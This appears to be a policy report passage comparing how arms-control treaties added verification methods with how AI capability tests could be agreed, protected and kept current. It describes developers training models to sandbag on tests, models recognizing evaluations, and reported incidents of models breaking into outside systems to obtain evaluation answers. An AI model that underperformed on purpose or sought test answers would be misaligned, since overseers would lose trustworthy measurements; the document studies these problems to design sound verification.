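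The Open Skies Treaty specified black-and-white film for optical cameras and left other recording formats to the commission. By 2007, according to an account by the commission's Sensor Working Group published by the OSCE, film was clearly becoming obsolete and digital cameras dominated aerial photography. Kodak later announced the end of two of the three film types it made for Open Skies. Every member faced the same shortage, and the commission adopted rules for digital cameras. States could now buy ordinary commercial systems and stop paying for film and chemical processing, according to a statement published by the OSCE. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) reports that a Russian An-30 aircraft was certified for digital equipment in 2014, seven years after the working group took up the subject.

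Under the new rules, the parties still had to certify each type of aircraft with its sensors, after a chance to examine them, before a camera could be used. SC Magazine's *Russia seeks to use ‘high-powered digital cameras’ on planes flying over U.S* gives the period for this as 120 days. When Russia applied for its longer-range Tu-154 in 2016, a US spokesperson quoted by UNIAN said that Russia could not use the digital sensor on treaty flights over any member until all of them agreed that it met the requirements. Preparation took much longer. A Russian official told Russian Aviation that his country had spent three years on about 300 flight and ground tests.

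Some American defence officials feared that Russia would learn more from digital pictures than from film. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the new cameras had the same 30-centimetre limit as the old ones and so added no capability. That is a good argument about sharpness, and it probably explains why the change was possible. The parties had limited what a picture could show, so they could be flexible about how the camera recorded it. Not everyone accepted this. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*, members of Congress tried in 2014 to bar the government from spending any money on certifying new Russian aircraft or sensors.

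The United States certified the Tu-154. In September 2018, Russia presented a newer aircraft, the Tu-214, and experts from 22 members inspected it for ten days outside Moscow. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018), a Russian official complained that the head of the American delegation refused to sign the final document and gave no reason. A week later, a State Department official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The next day, the government announced that it would certify the aircraft, and it did so on September 24, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports.

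The refusal lasted less than two weeks and would have achieved little, since the Tu-154 could already collect much the same imagery. The episode shows how a consensus rule lets a state hold up a method for unrelated reasons. *An Open Question* (Frank, 2020) places it in a series of disputes, some over where each side could fly, that led to the suspension of all Open Skies flights in 2018. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia left the following year.

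The Open Skies members approved digital cameras because they were all running out of film. Governments may have no similar shared need for a new AI test. If one government thinks a test will expose its model, it has a strong reason to withhold consent, and under the Open Skies rule its objection alone would block the test.

### Equipment lists under START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 gave similar work to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The parties could use the commission to agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". They could also use it to change the treaty's protocols without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. New START, which was signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026, gave the task to a Bilateral Consultative Commission and kept the same limit.

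The commission used this power in agreements from October 1992, published with its *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. Some changes were minor, such as replacing one Russian word for "any" with another and correcting a count of stored Soviet missiles from 60 to 66. Others replaced whole paragraphs of the inspection protocol. One agreement is confidential, so the published collection has only a note in its place.

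The agreement that came closest to adding a new method concerned the telemetry recordings that each side had to hand over on tape. Each side needed machines to read the tapes, so the United States and Russia agreed to give each other playback equipment and listed every item by quantity, make and model number. Russia had requested some of the equipment only that September, after an August demonstration in Washington. Each side had 60 days to deliver once the annex applied. The commission settled details of radiation detectors the same way. Inspectors used the detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

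START's lists were closed, but the parties could change them quickly if they all agreed. After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission had five member states, and an agreement might have waited a long time for the last signature. The new procedures treated silence as consent. A state that had not signed an agreement had 30 days from receiving the text to object by diplomatic note. If it sent no note, the agreement bound it, unless one of the signatories had exempted that agreement from the rule. This preserved each state's veto while preventing a slow ministry from blocking an agreement by failing to reply. A similar rule would be useful for AI tests that go out of date within months.

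The rule that changes must leave "substantive rights or obligations" alone can be hard to apply. A new tape player clearly meets it. A detector that could reveal a warhead's design would be more doubtful, even if it added only one line to an equipment list. Under START, the parties decided such questions themselves, without a court, in the same commission that was making the change.

### The test-ban treaty's duty to examine new technologies

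The CTBT's shared network uses four technologies: seismic stations, detectors for radioactive particles and gases, underwater microphones, and sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air. Under paragraph 11 of Article IV, the parties must cooperate in examining the "verification potential" of other technologies, such as satellites and the detection of electromagnetic pulses.

After examining a technology, the parties must still agree on a measure and adopt it, according to the US government's analysis of *Article IV*. They adopt it through Article VII, which covers amendments and technical changes, or, where appropriate, by putting it in the operational manuals. The manuals guide the network's daily running, so they could include a better way of operating an existing kind of station, but adding a monitoring technology to the network requires the full amendment procedure. A majority of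 all the parties must vote in favour, none may vote against, and the states that voted for the amendment must then ratify it. For many smaller changes, a recommendation from the treaty's Executive Council is enough if no party objects within 90 days.

None of this has operated, because the treaty is not in force. In September 2023, more than 86 states took part in the thirteenth conference on bringing it into force (CTBTO, 2025). The organisation was still a Preparatory Commission in June 2026 (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The signatories can study new technologies in the meantime, but they cannot yet put them through the Article VII procedure.

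### How far earlier consent stretches

A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, usually by ratifying it. A body that adds methods later relies on that consent, which the state gave before anyone knew what the methods would be. Governments disagree about how much the consent covers. The IAEA secretariat set out two views in its report of February 1995. One is that the agreements oblige the agency to verify that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, so they must also give it the powers to do so. The other is that the agency has only the powers that the text explicitly grants.

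Spain leaned towards the first view, citing the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its object and purpose. Egypt preferred the second view. The secretariat could have gained the most from a broad interpretation, but it told the Board that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied. It also did not want to rely on voluntary permission, because a state could withdraw it.

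Rosenthal and colleagues observe that governments argued surprisingly little about which measures needed new authority, because almost everyone preferred explicit new authority to a long quarrel. But it is now difficult for the agency to claim the same powers in a country without a protocol, since the protocol's existence implies "politically, if not also legally" that the agency lacks them there. An inspectorate that asks for a power it may already have weakens its claim to that power in any country that refuses.

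If inspectors use a technique for years and no party protests, this practice supports reading "objective methods" to include it. But in 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that parties that apply a treaty in a certain way are presumed to be interpreting it, not changing it, and that states have not generally recognized amendment by practice. For example, years of taking smears in declared plants would not have given the IAEA a right to enter undeclared ones.

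Whether a new method needs fresh ratification depends mostly on what the treaty's negotiators wrote. The Open Skies Treaty let its commission add new sensor categories without parliamentary approval, while the CTBT requires new monitoring technologies to go back to national governments for approval. In these treaties, governments seem to have kept more control where they allowed broader changes. The Open Skies commission could change almost anything about the sensors, but every member had a veto. The IAEA's Board can approve a method over a state's protests, but only for access that the state has already granted. Iran conceded more on both breadth and control in 2015, when it was bargaining for relief from sanctions.

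Governments also care who has the power to make changes. In 1993 the IAEA's Board set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment, using a list drawn up by a group of supplier countries. The United States suggested that the suppliers' later changes apply automatically unless someone objected within six months. Developing countries outside the group refused, and Rosenthal and colleagues record that the Board then had to approve each change. An AI agreement that automatically adopted the newest tests from an American or Chinese institute would probably meet the same resistance.

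Finally, a change that is valid between governments may still meet opposition at home. In 1997 the US Senate debated whether the President had to submit a memorandum on which states succeeded the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty. In the Congressional Record, one senator calls that demand "probably unconstitutional but certainly unwise", and a quoted legal opinion concludes that Congress could authorize the President to change arms-control obligations substantially by executive agreement, without a new treaty. Legislators who dislike a commission's decision can argue that it went beyond the treaty they approved, or try to block funding, as some did over the Russian cameras.

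| Procedure | Who proposes | Who approves | Can the inspected state refuse? | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, existing agreements (paragraph 74) | Secretariat | No approval required; the Board took note of sampling | Not where inspectors already have access | About 5 years from Iraq to the first baseline samples |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol, Article 6 | Secretariat | Board, by review without objection | No, except at undeclared locations | The protocol took under a year to negotiate; states are still joining |
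| IAEA, Additional Protocol, Article 9 (wide-area sampling) | Secretariat | Board | No, but it must be consulted and may offer other locations if it cannot give access | No known approval since 1997 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | IAEA | IAEA | No express veto | Hardly tested |
| Open Skies | Any party | Commission, by consensus; then certification of each aircraft type | Yes | About 7 years from first work on digital cameras to a certified aircraft |
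| START I and New START | Any party | Commission, by agreement of all parties | Yes | Weeks or months for telemetry players |
| CTBT, new technology | Any party | Majority of all parties with none against, then ratification | Yes, by voting against | Never used; treaty not in force |

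## What must be disclosed before a new method is used

A board or rival government usually wants information about a new method before agreeing to it, and a rule that requires this information is called a disclosure condition. States that watch each other by satellite under clauses like Article XII of the ABM Treaty face almost no disclosure conditions, while inspectors who carry an instrument into another country face many. They may have to announce the method, describe it, hand over the device for examination, share the data and show their conclusions to the inspected state.

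### From notice to conclusion

The least a state can disclose is that it will use a method. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Its verification protocol, in force since 1990, lets each side check the other's large tests in several ways, including measuring the explosion at the site and using seismic stations in the testing country. The verifying party has to say in advance which it will use. It can then change this choice only if the testing party moves the test or raises the planned yield above 50 kilotons. On-site measurement means putting cables in a hole close to the bomb, so the testing party needs time to plan for the verifying party's staff.

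Notice of an inspection can leave out what the inspected party most wants to know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state announced a flight 72 hours before its team arrived but revealed the route only on arrival, sometimes 24 hours before take-off. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, this schedule gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises but not to hide large military formations.

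START also required a technical description. At Votkinsk, a Russian missile plant where American monitors permanently checked what left the gates, the United States had to list its equipment by manufacturer and model, and it also supplied a document of technical specifications. The United States and Russia accepted both documents in April 1993, six months after the Americans had provided them, in a text included in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*.

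Because a written description can be incomplete, New START also required demonstrations of telemetry equipment. The inspected state, which had tested a missile, had to show the inspecting state how to read its recordings. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) sets out the procedure. The presenting side explained how it turned the radio signal into a recording, ran its playback equipment with every type of recording it planned to use, and answered questions. It then handed over the sample recordings with the information needed to interpret them. The samples could contain telemetry from a real launch or data with the same characteristics, so a state could prove that the equipment worked without disclosing telemetry from an extra launch.

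The receiving side could also buy the equipment. The American list consisted of one commercial playback machine, a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, a party that changed its recording format had to give a new demonstration only if the change required new or modified equipment. For smaller changes, it sent a written explanation and a test recording, and the other side could ask for a demonstration if these were not enough. An AI agreement could use a similar rule to avoid a full review each time somebody corrects a few test questions.

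Inspectors may also have to hand over the device itself, and treaties differ on what the host can do after examining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host little power. Under the convention's text, the technical secretariat of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the inspections, certifies and calibrates the equipment, keeps it in custody and protects it against alteration. The member states jointly approve the list of equipment. When inspectors arrive, the host may check that each item matches its approved description and has the right authenticating documents, and may exclude any item that fails. It may not otherwise restrict approved equipment that the secretariat considers necessary.

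Under New START, the host could impound any item it believed could do something unrelated to the inspection. START had a similar rule for cargo sent to monitored plants. If the two sides disagreed about an item, they recorded their views in a joint document, but the item stayed impounded during the dispute. An AI agreement with this wording would let a government refuse a test because it thought some questions had another purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording, a government would have to accept any approved test that arrived unaltered.

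Open Skies went furthest in sharing raw data. The film stayed on the aircraft until the flight ended, and the two sides then sealed it together. The observed state received a copy, and any other member could buy one. Sensors had to be commercially available to everyone, a rule that the Congressional Research Service says made this sharing possible. It traces the rule to Eastern European governments, which did not want to depend on Russian technology. Ordinary sensors might collect poorer data than the advanced ones NATO had hoped to use. However, a state accused on the basis of a photograph could look at the same photograph, which addresses much of the complaint that smaller states later made about satellites in the test-ban talks.

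Chemical weapons inspectors must show the inspected state their conclusions before anyone else acts on them. They present preliminary findings in writing at a meeting that must end within 24 hours of the inspection. They finish a confidential report within ten days, and the inspected state can attach its comments before the report goes to the head of the organisation. The state may also keep part of every chemical sample, so it can run its own tests if it disputes the result. When the secretariat sends samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories must examine them.

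### Trying the method at each other's test site

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union went beyond describing and examining equipment and tried a method together on two nuclear explosions. They had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty 14 years earlier but had not ratified it, officially because they disagreed about how to measure the size of a test.

The original plan was to measure tests from abroad with seismographs. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula:

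M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the strength of the seismic wave, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from past tests. The correction allows for differences in rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. Because the formula contains the logarithm of the yield, a modest error in the correction becomes a large error in kilotons. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

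The United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations based on such estimates. It kept its values for A and B secret, so Soviet scientists could not fully check the calculation. The treaty's first protocol would have helped, because it required both sides to exchange the true yields of some past tests. But the exchange depended on ratification and did not happen until June 1988.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes how senior American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They settled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which both sides made on-site measurements of one explosion in Nevada and one at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. They tried a method called hydrodynamic measurement. A team lowers cables into a hole near the bomb and records how far the shock wave has travelled at each instant.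 A larger explosion drives a stronger shock, so the team can calculate the yield without knowing how the rock between the two countries carries seismic waves. Each government saw how the other's equipment behaved and what it recorded, and learned what it was like to have foreign instruments next to a live weapon.

The 1990 protocol gave both parties the right to use the method on tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. To keep both sides in practice during the first five years, if one side conducted fewer than two tests above that size in a year, the other could still measure two of that side's largest tests. The stated purposes were to build confidence and to improve each side's own remote monitoring.

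The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of the experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. van der Vink and Paine would probably think this gives the experiments too much credit. They argue that the delay had more to do with disputes inside the US government over whether to limit testing at all than with the problem the experiments solved. They also find that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit when the best estimate of the bias is used. A joint trial can still remove sincere doubts about a method, and it makes it harder for a party to keep claiming doubts it doesn't have.

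### Devices that both sides have to trust

When inspectors use a device at a secret site, the hosts need to be sure that it reveals nothing beyond what the treaty allows, and the inspectors need to be sure that nobody has altered it to produce a falsely reassuring result. These aims conflict because the more the hosts handle the device to check for hidden functions, the more chances they have to tamper with it.

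New START required extensive precautions before inspectors used radiation detectors on objects such as a missile's ballast. Before using its own detectors, the inspecting party sent a sample set, which the host had 30 days to accept or refuse. The host could also partly dismantle later sets. The equipment then went into tamper-proof containers. Before an inspection, the team checked the containers and tested a detector against a small radioactive source of known strength.

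At the base, the team measured the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile and calculated a comparison number from it. It then measured the object twice. If the average of the two measurements was no higher than the comparison number, the object counted as non-nuclear.

In 2017 the two countries tightened the rules in another agreement of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. If it turned out that a detector could measure anything besides neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country. Each side could also put its own seals on the carrying cases. An earlier agreement required the equipment for checking the seals on the storage containers to be of a make that both sides could buy. The host again had 30 days to consent or to refuse with reasons. Inspectors could use this equipment only where they entered the country and could not take it to the missile base.

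This procedure works because ballast emits hardly any neutrons, so the measurement reveals little. Confirming that an object is a warhead is much harder. The most informative measurement is a gamma-ray spectrum, which shows how much radiation the object emits at each energy, but a detailed spectrum could reveal features of the weapon's design.

An information barrier is a set of hardware and procedures designed to solve this problem. The detector and a small computer sit inside a closed box. The computer analyses the spectrum and checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. The box then shows a green light for yes or a red light for no, and erases the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together, but no treaty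 has yet relied on an information barrier.

The barrier protects the hosts but leaves the inspectors worse off, since they see only a light. They can test the box on harmless sources with known contents, but a hidden switch could make it behave differently in front of a real warhead. The inspectors would like to take the box apart after the measurement. The hosts will not allow that because the box might still contain some trace of the spectrum.

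One answer is for the host to supply several identical boxes. Before any measurement, the inspectors choose one at random for the warhead and take others home to dismantle, so the host never has to let anyone examine a box that has been near a warhead. Suppose there are ten boxes, the inspectors dismantle one, and they always recognize tampering in a box they dismantle. A dishonest host does best by altering five. The chance that the inspectors use an altered box and dismantle a sound one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. If the inspectors may dismantle five boxes, the host does best by altering only one, and its chance of success falls to 10 per cent.

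### Why an AI test cannot simply be shown

A capability evaluation raises the same two worries. The company whose model is being tested may fear that some questions have another purpose, since a rival could write questions to extract the model's training data or to collect enough detailed answers to help train a model of its own. The inspecting party may fear that somebody has leaked or altered the test.

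An inspecting party can reassure the host by letting it examine a camera or neutron detector, and loses little by doing so. Knowing a camera's resolution may help a state hide a missile, but it does not change the missile itself, and states can ban deliberate concealment. Disclosure weakens an AI test far more because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model on them.

Under an agreement that limits capabilities, a developer would more often want such training to lower a model's score than to raise it, though people usually worry about inflated scores. The developer could train the model to sandbag on the hacking tasks in the test while leaving the underlying skill intact. If the test measured how well a model's safeguards resist misuse, the developer would want a high score and could block only the attacks on the list. In either case, the score would no longer be good evidence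 about tasks outside the test.

Following several of the treaty precedents would therefore ruin an AI test. Under the Open Skies rule on sensors, every party could get a copy of the questions. Sharing the raw data would reveal each question along with the model's answer. Even in a joint trial, where two governments could cheaply try out a new test on a model that both can download, each would need the questions to check the other's result, and neither could be sure of keeping them secret from its own developers. Giving notice and sharing conclusions would do much less harm.

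Some questions are also dangerous to disclose. A good question about making a pathogen, together with its answer key, could teach readers something about how to make one, and it would show a rival government what the scientists who wrote it know.

### Four ways to protect the questions

All the remedies below assume that the developer cannot read the questions while its model answers them. If the test runs on the developer's own computers, keeping the questions hidden requires special hardware.

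The inspecting party publishes the test's subject, format, number of tasks, scoring rules and the tools the model may use, along with a few sample tasks, and keeps the other tasks secret. This resembles the Open Skies practice of announcing a flight without its route. The sample recordings under New START served much the same purpose as sample tasks would. CAISI treats its private test, PortBench, in roughly the same way.

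This protects the questions well, but it gives the developer some idea of what will be tested. If the developer responds by making its model worse at that whole kind of task, the agreement has largely achieved its aim, provided that nobody can easily restore the skill. But the developer could instead train the model to recognize the test format and deliberately underperform. The host also has to trust the inspecting party that the hidden questions match the description. A test of 1,000 hacking tasks could include 20 questions about how the company trains its models, and nobody on the host's side would know until the model had answered them, and perhaps not even then.

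**The inspecting party can commit to its questions before the test and reveal them afterwards.** A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. The inspecting party calculates c = H(r, T), where T is the file containing the test, r is a long random number and H is a public formula called a hash function. It gives c to the host before the test. Afterwards it reveals r and T, and the host repeats the calculation. If the result is c, the host knows that the questions were not changed after the inspecting party saw the answers, because it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents the host from guessing short questions and checking its guesses against c. The host can commit to the model's weights in the same way, so that neither side can swap the questions or the weights undetected once the test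 has begun.

A commitment proves that a test is unchanged but not that it is fair, and the host can object only after its model has answered. Once the inspecting party reveals its questions, developers can train on them, so it needs new ones for every inspection. It may be unable to reveal dangerous questions at all.

The two sides can limit this problem by making a separate fingerprint for each question and opening only a random selection. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 questions are improper and the host may open 50 that it picks at random. The host has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one improper question. If just one is improper, the chance is 5 per cent. Opening a sample would therefore deter a government from filling a test with intrusive questions, but it would probably miss one or two well-chosen ones.

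**A neutral panel could review the questions.** It would read every question before use to check that it concerned the capability the agreement limits and was not a way of extracting company secrets. The panel could then certify the test's fingerprint. At the time of the test, the host would check that the fingerprint matched, much as a state checks the documents on a chemical inspector's equipment. This is the only one of the four remedies in which someone other than the author examines every question in advance while the developer sees none of them.

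The secrecy of the test then depends on the panel's members. A leak would be hard to detect, because a model trained to fail the questions would look much like a model without the skill. It could also be hard to find people both sides accept as neutral, since many of those who can judge a test of advanced hacking or virology are current or former employees of the governments and companies concerned. Dividing the questions among several reviewers would limit the damage from any one leak, but no reviewer could then judge the test as a whole.

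The two governments can draw test tasks at random from a large agreed pool. Both contribute tasks and can read all of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones will appear in a given test. To make a fair draw from N tasks, each side commits to a secret number, and then both reveal their numbers, a and b. The remainder when a + b is divided by N determines the first task, and they repeat the procedure for the rest. If at least one side chose its number at random, the other cannot steer the result.

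Drawing tasks at random from a pool helps the host most, because it can reject improper tasks before they enter the pool and its rival cannot choose the tasks that would embarrass it most. But the draw does very little to stop preparation. If a developer has trained its model on a share p of the pool, on average a share p of the drawn tasks will be familiar, however many are drawn. A large pool helps only if preparing for each task takes a lot of work, and a developer could easily train a model on 100,000 written questions. A program that builds a new simulated network for every test would do better, because the developer could not train the model on the answers in advance. The developer could still train the model to recognize such simulations and fail on purpose.

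The two governments could make preparation easier to catch by keeping half the pool hidden. They would have to choose that half at random, perhaps with the neutral panel's help, so that both halves were about equally difficult. Suppose a model then solved 15 per cent of 200 disclosed tasks and 45 per cent of 200 hidden ones. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, and the inspecting party would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model to fail. A model that sandbagged on every test would score low on both halves, so this check would not detect it.

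The remedies can be combined. For the seventh test in the opening case, the suspicious government could publish a description and some samples, let a panel review the questions, and give the other side a fingerprint of the questions before the test and a random selection of them afterwards. It would lose only the questions it revealed. The other government would still have to let its model answer questions that none of its own people had read. If it insisted on reading every question first, the main option left would be the open pool, which gives the inspecting party the least protection against a developer who prepares for the test.

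## Why a fixed list of AI tests stops measuring capability

Secret questions are hard for a developer to prepare for, but a secret test can still go out of date. Even if the two governments with six tests in their annex both behave honestly, within a year or two they might learn little from the six scores about what a new model can do.

### What each kind of evaluation needs

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a set of questions with an answer key. Whoever creates it must know the subject well enough to write hard questions and answer them correctly, which is difficult even for specialists. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in June 2026 it fixed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

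In an agent task, evaluators build an environment, give the model tools and a goal, and check whether it reaches the goal. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on one such environment, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model starts on one computer without login details and has to take administrative control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

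Agent tasks vary so much that a model has no single cyber score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on three sets of tasks. The model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once and averaged 59 per cent on longer attack scenarios. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the hardest.

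Neither questions nor agent tasks show how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure that with an uplift trial, in which they compare the results of volunteers who work with the model and volunteers who work without it. If an agreement bans models that give a novice substantial help, this is the most direct test of compliance, but it is slow. Researchers need enough volunteers with the right level of skill, and in biology they also need a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. AISI did not measure how much the models in its Zero Energy tests could help a human attacker.

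Experts can also probe a model without a fixed set of tasks, following up whatever looks promising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that expert-led assessments found that the model could break into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws when its usual safeguards were off. A list of known flaws could not have revealed this ability. But two teams of experts will try different things, so it is hard to repeat an assessment or set a pass mark for it.

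Evaluators who have the model's weights can also train it further on similar tasks, to bring out ability that ordinary prompting leaves unused. They can also examine the numerical activity inside the model as it works. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used simple classifiers on this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Such findings are useful clues, but they do not measure capability. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude, much as the UN Scientific Advisory Board does, that methods for reading a model's internals do not yet provide conclusive evidence.

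Negotiators would probably fill an annex with question sets and agent tasks, because these produce a score that both sides can compare with a maximum.

### Tests run out of room

AI models nearly solved Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, in a little over a year. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 31 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September.

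Part of the rise came from the corrections, since Epoch AI found that scores went up across the board on the new version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, which left 41 of the original 48. GPT-6 Astra's score means it solved 40 of those 41, so even a much better model could solve only one more.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. They measure this with an index:

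S = exp(−(Δ/E)²)

Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, and E is the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9 per cent for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent for those over five years old, though the age trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to have lower index values. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to support a conclusion.

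By this index, Tier 4 is not saturated. The formula gives about 0.18, which counts as low, for the five models in OpenAI's comparison because the fifth model scored only 73.2 per cent. The best model can therefore have no room left to improve its score on a test that still separates the others.

An arms-control limit would be a maximum, so a model that scores 98 per cent still exceeds a limit of 50 per cent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark may remain useful as a coarse filter. But the parties could no longer tell from its scores whether a new model is slightly or far more capable than the last one. Once most new models exceed the limit, including some that worry neither government, the parties will be tempted to ignore it.

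A test can also be too hard to give any warning. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it completed. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and they faced no human defenders. Even so, there were no partial successes between the two results to prompt a discussion.

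### Questions and answers leak

SWE-bench Verified, the public software test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, takes its tasks from public code that many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

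Faulty grading could also make scores on SWE-bench Verified too low. OpenAI audited 27.6 per cent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions. Since leakage could inflate the same scores, nobody could tell the net effect from the score.

OpenAI tried to measure the effect of leakage on hacking scores. On ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI then built a version from 20 serious flaws, dating from June to August 2026, in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this version and Sol scored 5.5 per cent. Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Sol's score also rose to 11.5 per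 cent in a run that hit the step limit less often.

A developer's access to the questions does not always raise its scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should have done better on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the withheld ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the model benefited from OpenAI's access.

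Some models have tried to find the answers to their tests. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, to get the answers to an evaluation. AISI found that a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems during a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve.

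One remedy is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open mathematical problems and gave each model $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent). This list also goes out of date. By late October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so Epoch AI tracks whether each model's training data ended before the solutions appeared. The method works in mathematics because a computer can check a proof without an answer key, but there is no similar way to check an answer about making a pathogen.

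If an agreement sets a maximum score, accidental leakage of test answers mostly causes false alarms, because a model that has memorized them may exceed the limit without having the dangerous skill.

### The same model scores higher

A better way of running a test can change the result, even if the questions stay secret and hard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows this with a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and manage its memory. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The provider's harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations.

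| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score in per cent | Provider's harness, score in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

If an agreement set a maximum of 50 per cent, Astra would comply at medium effort in the standard harness but exceed the limit at high effort. In the provider's harness, it would far exceed the limit at every effort level. The best run in the provider's harness also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness. These tasks are puzzles, not weapons tasks, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But the same kind of improvement could affect any long task that requires the model to remember what it has learned.

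Negotiators could make the score repeatable by writing the harness, effort and budget into the annex, but a criminal or a foreign army could use a different harness. Prices also change. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long AISI hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with the DeepSeek model, which is weaker but might not need to succeed often.

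### Models recognize the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test. That figure alone does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, or that it changed its behaviour as a result. The test also concerned how the model chose to behave, whereas a capability limit depends on what the model is able to do.

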